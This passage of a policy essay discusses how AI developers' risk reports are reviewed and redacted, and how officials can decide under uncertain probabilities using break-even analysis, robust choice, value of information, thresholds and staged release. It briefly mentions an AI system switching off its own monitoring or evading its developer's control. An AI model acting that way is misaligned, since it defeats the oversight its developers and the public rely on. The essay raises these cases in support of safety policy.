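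Congress had not passed a law on the subject by early December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), one discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would not need an invitation, but the public would still depend on what they were allowed to publish.

### What secrecy protects

DHS had good reason to classify the BTRA. A ranking of biological agents by expected deaths, with the chance of success at each step, would help anyone planning an attack. The same applies to details of how an AI model helped someone past a difficult step in making a pathogen, or of a trick that defeats a developer's safeguards.

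Anthropic gave a different reason for its redactions in November. Disclosing information that helps competitors build more capable models could cost the company money, and it could also make the world more dangerous by speeding up a race. Because the same facts could have both effects, an outsider can't tell from a redaction which one the company wanted to avoid, and the company can't easily prove that it would have withheld the facts for safety alone.

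The first committee could read the classified BTRA, but the peer reviewers of its report could not. They had to accept the committee's description of the assessment, and DHS made a good case that the description was wrong in places. Readers of METR's November assessment are in the same position. They can see that METR is careful and that Anthropic's public wording was misleadingly exact, but they can't repeat the analysis.

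Giving outsiders more access creates a risk of leaks. METR limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models only by code names. It sorts everything it holds into six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material only a few staff may see (METR, 2026). Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026, and attackers later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer can reasonably ask a reviewer for strong security before sharing its files. But attackers also target developers, so the reviewer's security only has to be good enough that attacking the reviewer is no easier than attacking the developer.

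### Checking results without publishing everything

Someone without a stake in the result should judge the redactions as well as the conclusions. METR did this in its first review of Anthropic, in October 2025, when it compared the public report with the full one and found the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). The February 2026 report relied heavily on internal tests and surveys that the public could not see, and METR said it had not reviewed whether leaving out this evidence was appropriate. Readers should expect every reviewer to assess whether the omissions are appropriate.

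The reviewers' own work needs checking too. An expert with a security clearance who did not help write the review could compare its factual claims with the secret documents. This might have caught the first BTRA committee's confusion over the disease model before the committee published its review.

Disclosure can also vary with the reader. The public might get the conclusions, the methods and a list of what was left out. A regulator would get the full report, and a few cleared reviewers would also get the raw data and permission to question staff. BARDA's experience shows that officials who have to act on an assessment belong in one of the two groups with more access, since a finished document wasn't enough for them.

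A research method that would help a competitor today may be common knowledge in a year, while instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous. A developer could therefore set a date for publishing each passage it redacts for commercial reasons. Outsiders would eventually learn whether the hidden evidence had supported the conclusion.

Many users need a working copy of the model more than they need its secret inputs. The Environmental Protection Agency prefers nonproprietary models. When it has to use a proprietary one, its guidance calls for public documents that explain the theory, how the developers checked the software for errors, and why the results are good enough for a decision. Outsiders should also get the input and output data where feasible, so that they can reproduce the results. The 2010 committee recommended that DHS consider this guidance.

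A shared file can be useful even with some inputs missing. Suppose the owner of the bus depot won't reveal how often an intruder would get past the guards, because arsonists could use the figure. The owner instead gives a range of 30 to 50 percent and publishes the rest of the spreadsheet. Anyone can then calculate that the expected loss is between $6,900 and $11,500 a year. If the highest acceptable loss is $15,000, the secret number can't change the decision, so outsiders don't need to see it. If the limit is $10,000, the number could change the decision, so a cleared reviewer should check whether it is below about 43 percent.

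An AI developer could do the same with a model of misuse risk. It would replace the success rates from its most sensitive tests with ranges, publish the risk model, and let health officials or insurers enter their own estimates of how many people would attempt an attack. A reviewer with a security clearance would confirm that the true rates lie within the ranges. This works only if the developer has a quantitative risk model to share, and most risk reports are still mainly qualitative.

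Developers will sometimes think a reviewer has made a mistake, and they may be right, as DHS was about the disease model. They should be able to correct factual errors before publication and ask reviewers to remove real secrets. They don't need the power to edit the conclusions or veto the review. A company that disagrees can publish a rebuttal alongside the review, as DHS did.

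## Deciding when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Outside reviewers can find mistakes in a risk estimate but can't supply evidence that doesn't exist, so even after the best possible review, an official may still face expert estimates that differ by a factor of 200. Waiting for the experts to agree is also a decision and may be a bad one.

Several methods of risk analysis don't require a single trusted probability. DHS could have used them, but the National Research Council committee saw little evidence that the department knew the full range of risk analysis tools, including those designed for very uncertain problems.

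### Break-even analysis

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would halve the chance of an attack that does $100 billion in damage. An analyst can work out how likely the attack would have to be for the safeguard to pay for itself:

Break-even chance = cost ÷ (share of risk removed × loss) = $50 million ÷ (0.5 × $100 billion) = 0.001

If the chance of the attack is above 0.1 percent a year, the safeguard saves more than it costs on average. The official only has to judge whether the true chance is above or below that figure, which is easier than estimating the chance precisely. If every expert's estimate is between 0.5 and 5 percent, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

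For severe AI risks, the experts' range will often include the break-even point. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of forecasts for a major human-caused outbreak ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent a year, with a median of 0.3 percent. If experts gave the same answers about this attack, the safeguard would save an expected $2.5 million a year at the low figure, $150 million at the median and $500 million at the high one. Even a much better model might not show whether the safeguard is worth its cost. Mature models of natural hazards can be wrong by a factor of ten, and with that much uncertainty the true probability behind an estimate of 0.3 percent could be anywhere from 0.03 to 3 percent.

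An official who gives every forecaster equal weight can still conclude that the mean forecast is more than three times the break-even chance. A quarter of the forecasts were at least 1 percent and another quarter were at least 0.3 percent, so the mean is at least 0.325 percent whatever the other half said. But the most worried quarter of the forecasters account for over three quarters of that minimum, so the official should find out why they are worried.

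The other inputs need checking too. If the safeguard removed 5 percent of the risk instead of 50 percent, the break-even chance would be 1 percent.

### Did counterterrorism spending pay for itself?

Mueller and Stewart applied this method to the United States in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014). They estimated that yearly spending on domestic counterterrorism had grown by $75 billion since the September 11 attacks. They assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public removed 45 percent of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 50 percent. They then calculated how many attacks would have to occur each year, if nobody did anything to stop them, for the new spending to break even. They made a similar calculation for the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget, generously assuming that it removed 90 percent of the risk.

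The table uses their loss figures. Some of the results for the FBI come from applying their formula to attack types they did not work out separately.

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed to justify $75 billion a year | Attacks needed to justify the FBI's $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year | 33 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 7 a year |
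| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 2 every 3 years |
| September 11, 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 60 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 1 every 7 years | 1 every 300 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 1,500 years |

Mueller and Stewart compared these rates with the public record. In the twelve years after September 2001, 54 cases came to light in which Islamist terrorists had planned or committed violence in the United States. The attackers killed 19 people, and few of the plots could have done $500 million in damage. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the increase in spending was probably too large, though some people might find the FBI's share justified. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, an earlier article of theirs, had put the break-even point at 167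 attacks a year that each did $1 billion in damage.

The spending works against every type of attack at once, so no single type has to justify the whole budget. Ten London-sized attacks a year and one on the scale of September 11 every two years would together justify the $75 billion.

Mueller and Stewart answered several objections. Some officials said the authorities had secretly stopped major plots. But police agencies usually publicize their successes, and when Dana Priest of the Washington Post asked officials for examples, even in general terms, they gave her none. Security might also have deterred people from attempting attacks, but a determined attacker could easily have found an unguarded target.

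Another objection is that the loss estimates are too low. The National Research Council committee pointed out that counting only deaths and money leaves out the social harm caused by fear, so terrorism tends to rank well below natural hazards and accidents. A study for DHS suggested valuing a life lost to terrorism at twice the usual amount. Mueller and Stewart did count indirect economic losses, and they noted that the Fort Hood shooting did not seem to spread much fear. They also argued that officials should be roughly neutral toward risk, since money spent on calming the public could save more lives elsewhere. Even if every loss in the table were doubled, the spending would have to prevent 150 Boston-sized attacks a year to break even, so this objection doesn't justify the spending if the main danger is attacks of that size.

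The calculation is much less conclusive for the largest attacks. If a nuclear attack on New York would happen once every 33 years on average without protection, there is still a 70 percent chance of seeing none in twelve years. Mueller and Stewart think such an attack very unlikely, and they may be right, but a record of small plots can hardly confirm it. Break-even analysis of an AI catastrophe has the same limitation. Officials can use it to calculate how likely the catastrophe would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost, but they can't learn from the historical record whether it is that likely.

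### Choosing for the worst case in the range

Robust choice uses the whole uncertainty set, meaning every probability estimate consistent with the evidence. The best option is the one whose worst expected loss across that set is smallest:

min over options, max over probabilities in the set, of: expected loss

Brown and Cox recommend this rule when a defender can't tell what an attacker knows. They note that when the set contains only one estimate, the rule just minimizes expected loss. An assessor with better evidence can therefore use the same rule with a smaller set.

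The table below shows the rule applied to the safeguard above, with an uncertainty set from 0.005 to 1 percent. The last column shows the results if the safeguard instead cost $400 million a year. The totals include the cost of the safeguard.

| Yearly chance of attack | No safeguard | Safeguard at $50 million | Safeguard at $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | $5 million | $52.5 million | $402.5 million |
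| 1% | $1,000 million | $550 million | $900 million |

Without the safeguard, the worst expected cost is $1 billion a year, so robust choice means buying the safeguard at either price. That seems sensible at $50 million but too cautious at $400 million, because at the median estimate of 0.3 percent the safeguard would save only $150 million a year.

The recommendation also depends heavily on which estimates the assessor includes. Every option does worst at the highest probability, so only the highest estimate affects the choice. If that estimate were 0.7 percent instead of 1 percent, an assessor using robust choice would reject the $400 million safeguard. If the assessor included one forecaster's estimate of 10 percent, the assessor would approve a safeguard costing almost $5 billion a year. The assessor should therefore write down the rule for including estimates before seeing how each one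 would affect the decision.

A related method, minimax regret, is less one-sided. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available, and the assessor picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. At $400 million, buying the safeguard could waste up to $397.5 million a year, while going without it could cost up to $100 million more than buying it. An assessor using minimax regret would therefore reject the safeguard at that price but accept it at $50 million. When the two methods disagree, the choice depends on how much extra the official is willing to pay for protection against the worst case, which more calculation won't settle.

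Both methods are biased if the list of harms is incomplete. An AI model that refuses all questions about viruses might delay a vaccine. If the assessor counts only deaths from attacks, robust choice will favor the refusal even when the delay would kill more people.

### When more research is worth its cost

An official who can't decide may want to pay for a study first. The value of information is the amount by which a study would improve the decision on average. If no possible result would change the decision, the study has no value for that decision, however much it improves the estimate.

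Suppose the official thinks the yearly chance of attack is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.3 percent. The average is 0.155 percent, which is above the break-even chance, so without further research the official should buy the $50 million safeguard. A study that revealed the true figure would change this choice only if the figure were 0.01 percent. In that case the official would avoid spending $50 million to prevent $5 million in expected losses, a gain of $45 million. The chance of that result is 50 percent, so the study is worth up to $22.5 million for each year the decision stands. A real study would be worth less because it might give the wrong answer.

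If the official were instead unsure whether the chance was 0.2 or 0.4 percent, the study would not help decide whether to adopt the safeguard, because the safeguard is worthwhile at either figure.

The $22.5 million depends on the official's even odds between the two figures, which are as hard to defend as any other probability. But the check for worthless research doesn't require those odds. Before a developer starts an uplift trial, its managers can write down what they would do after each possible result. If they would do the same thing in every case, they should spend the money on something else, unless the trial will inform a later decision.

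### Safeguards that help against several hazards

Officials can sometimes avoid relying on a doubtful probability by choosing a safeguard with other benefits. Suppose the $50 million safeguard is a network of laboratories that would also prevent $30 million a year in losses from natural outbreaks. Protection against the unlikely attack then has to justify only the remaining $20 million, so the break-even chance falls from 0.1 to 0.04 percent. If the savings from natural outbreaks reached $50 million, the laboratories would pay for themselves even if no attack came.

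The National Research Council committee, which favored comparing remedies this way, cited evidence that the extra benefits can be real. The number of epidemiologists and other specialists whom health departments hired with federal preparedness grants doubled between 2001 and 2006, and hospitals that received such grants reported handling common medical disasters better. Better emergency response near chemical plants could also reduce the harm from accidents, and might make the plants less attractive to terrorists.

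This method favors general protection over safeguards against a single danger, which is usually an advantage when nobody knows which danger is greatest. But an agency that funded only measures with everyday benefits could leave the most unusual risks unaddressed. For example, a hospital improvement that helps in every flood may do nothing against an AI system that evades its developer's control.

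### How the Port Authority used a model well

The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey used a DHS blast simulation and the risk software TRAM to choose among several ways of protecting a facility against a bomb. This was a question that a model could answer. The simulation was worth doing because its result could change the choice, and because it modeled the physics of the problem, it didn't depend on guesses about terrorists' plans. Every option protected the same facility against the same kind of attack, so if the analysts had overestimated the chance of an attack by a factor of ten, they would have overestimated every option's benefit by the same factor and the ranking would not have changed.

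But that error would have mattered if the leaders had asked whether to protect the facility at all, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The committee warned that TRAM's comparisons of safeguards could mislead and advised using the tool cautiously. The Port Authority's leaders also valued TRAM for the legal protection that comes from following a recognized procedure, a benefit unrelated to the tool's accuracy.

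### Capability thresholds and numerical limits for AI

A capability threshold lets an AI developer act on a test result without estimating a probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these thresholds often omit outside factors, such as who might attack. A threshold that omits them stays the same when the number of attackers grows, even though the same capability has become more dangerous.

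A threshold's wording can also weaken it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a literal reading, if two companies release equally helpful models, neither model uniquely enables the scenario, so neither company has to act.

Developers who measure added risk have a similar problem, because they use different baselines. Some compare their model with human performance, others with competitors' models. Suppose each new release adds 10 percent to the risk from the best model already available, and everyone considers that acceptable. After ten releases, the risk is 2.6 times what it was at the start. Measuring each release against the tools available in one fixed year would reveal the increase.

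A numerical limit states the acceptable risk directly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes limits on expected harm from misuse, with a different approach for AI that automates AI research. For each field, such as biological weapons, assessors would model representative scenarios, estimate the harm with and without AI, and find test scores that indicate how much harm an AI model would add. If a regulator allows ten expected deaths a year and the scenario is an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, the AI model may add at most 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of an outbreak. If experts think a model scoring 60 on a test would add 0.004 points and one scoring 70 would add 0.02, the capability threshold should lie between those scores.

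Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could compare developers' risk estimates with limits set in advance. They leave the choice of limits to policymakers, because it depends on values as well as evidence. Setting a limit would require someone to state openly how much risk is acceptable, preferably before a company has a finished product to sell. The same limit would apply to all developers, and auditors could check the calculations.

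The main argument against numerical limits is that nobody can measure whether a developer complies. It would take about 30,000 years without an outbreak to show, at 95 percent confidence, that the yearly chance of one was below 0.01 percent. A developer would therefore rely on expert estimates, and when those differ by a factor of 200, replacing a few experts could be enough to meet the limit.

Expected harm also treats very different dangers as equal. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people counts the same as the certain death of 1,000. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that the severity of human extinction appears to be infinite. Any probability of extinction above zero would then put expected harm over any limit, for careful and reckless developers alike.

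These objections are strong when a regulator uses the limit to approve a model, but weaker when it uses the limit to refuse one. A risk estimate that leaves out many scenarios can still show that the included ones are too dangerous, if their risks are estimated soundly. A stated limit also gives developers a reason to set a capability threshold at one score instead of another. Regulators should therefore set numerical limits, but they shouldn't accept an estimate below the limit as proof of safety.

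Some rules don't require a probability estimate. Touzet and colleagues examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine estimates of risk with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Jackson and colleagues point to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which prohibit certain risks instead of managing them. A comparable rule for AI might forbid giving any AI system the power to switch off its own monitoring, and an inspector could check compliance by examining the permissions in the software. It is much harder to guarantee what a model will try to do, because developers don't design its internal workings by hand.

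### Safety cases and staged release

A safety case can also serve as a decision rule. The developer may release a system only if its written argument that the system is safe convinces a reviewer, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The argument might not need a probability if the developer can show that the model lacks an ability it would need to cause a catastrophe, but this will stop working once models acquire that ability.

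After that, the decision usually depends on the uncertain numbers again. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a test from safety engineering under which the person responsible for a risk may accept it if reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement gained. Suppose a developer declines to pay for the $400 million safeguard. If the chance of attack is 0.3 percent, the safeguard would prevent $150 million in expected losses, and a reviewer might agree that the price is too high. If the chance is 1 percent, it would prevent $500 million and be worth buying, so the reviewer still has to decide which probability to believe.

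A developer can replace some of the guesswork with observation by releasing a model in stages. The developer gives the model to a small group, watches how they use it, and widens access if nothing goes wrong. What the developer learns at each stage is valuable because it can change the next decision.

Releasing a model to a small group of early users mostly reveals common problems. If one user in 10,000 would attempt something seriously harmful in a given month, a developer with 1,000 early users has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing an attempt in the first month. Developers also tend to choose early users they trust, which lowers the chance further. Staged release helps only if the developer can reverse it. A developer can cut off access to a model on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

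Delaying a stage keeps the later choices open. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause protects the public from misuse of the new models, but not from anything that goes wrong while the company's own staff use them.

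### Acting on a forecast

A developer that waits until its data show it has crossed a threshold may act too late. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is making progress in one year that would otherwise take two years, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold if it either observes or expects that pace. In its filing to go public, Anthropic stated on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold, basing the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

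According to a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since this one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Anthropic had a good reason not to wait. By the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already complete. In its first filing, in October, the company warned that it might not recognize an acceleration until afterward, and a week later it added that this had happened before. If the forecast is right, waiting would also have let AI speed up AI research under weaker controls, whereas if it is wrong, Anthropic will only have tightened its controls too early.

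Outsiders can't judge the forecast. The filing does not say which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR also could not disclose forecasts for future models in its assessment of the company. This matters because a company that didn't want the extra work could easily avoid a threshold that depends on expectations by forecasting slower progress. A developer that acts on a forecast, or decides not to, should publish what it expects and by what date, so that others can later check whether it was right.

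The threshold also binds Anthropic only loosely. The policy includes plans to record critical development work, look for suspicious behavior by staff and AI systems, and test models' alignment systematically. But it lists stricter measures only as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy voluntary, and the company can rewrite it. Three new versions took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026.

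Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company postponed training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Amodei also called for legal limits that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A law would prevent developers from changing the thresholds themselves, but legislators would still have to decide whether a forecast is enough to trigger it and who makes the forecast.

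### What a weak model can support

The National Research Council committee wanted risk analysis to distinguish between options and to improve on what officials could decide from experience and intuition. A model can do this even if its estimate of the total risk is badly wrong.

Analysts can often rank safeguards against the same risk without knowing its probability, because that number, the most doubtful one, cancels out of the comparison. Mueller and Stewart cite a study of shopping centers in which encouraging people to report suspicious packages reduced the risk of terrorism by 60 percent. Searching bags at the entrances reduced it by 15 percent and cost more. Reporting is the better purchase whether the yearly chance of an attack is one in ten or one in a million. The ranking becomes less reliable if the safeguards address different risks or if one of them drives attackers to another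 target. It also can't show how much to spend in total, which depends on the chance of an attack.

Analysts can also use a weak risk model to identify a bottleneck, the step that an attacker is least likely to complete. Take again the attack whose three steps have a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance of success. Even if each estimate is off by up to a factor of two, the third step is still the hardest, because its chance of success is at most 20 percent and the others are at least 25 percent. A developer can reasonably prioritize preventing its AI model from helping with that step.

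But the same errors make the model useless for certifying that the risk is below a limit. The central estimate of the probability of completing all three steps is 4.5 percent, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 20 percent. If the law allowed no more than 5 percent, the developer could not tell whether it was complying, even though it would know which step to protect.
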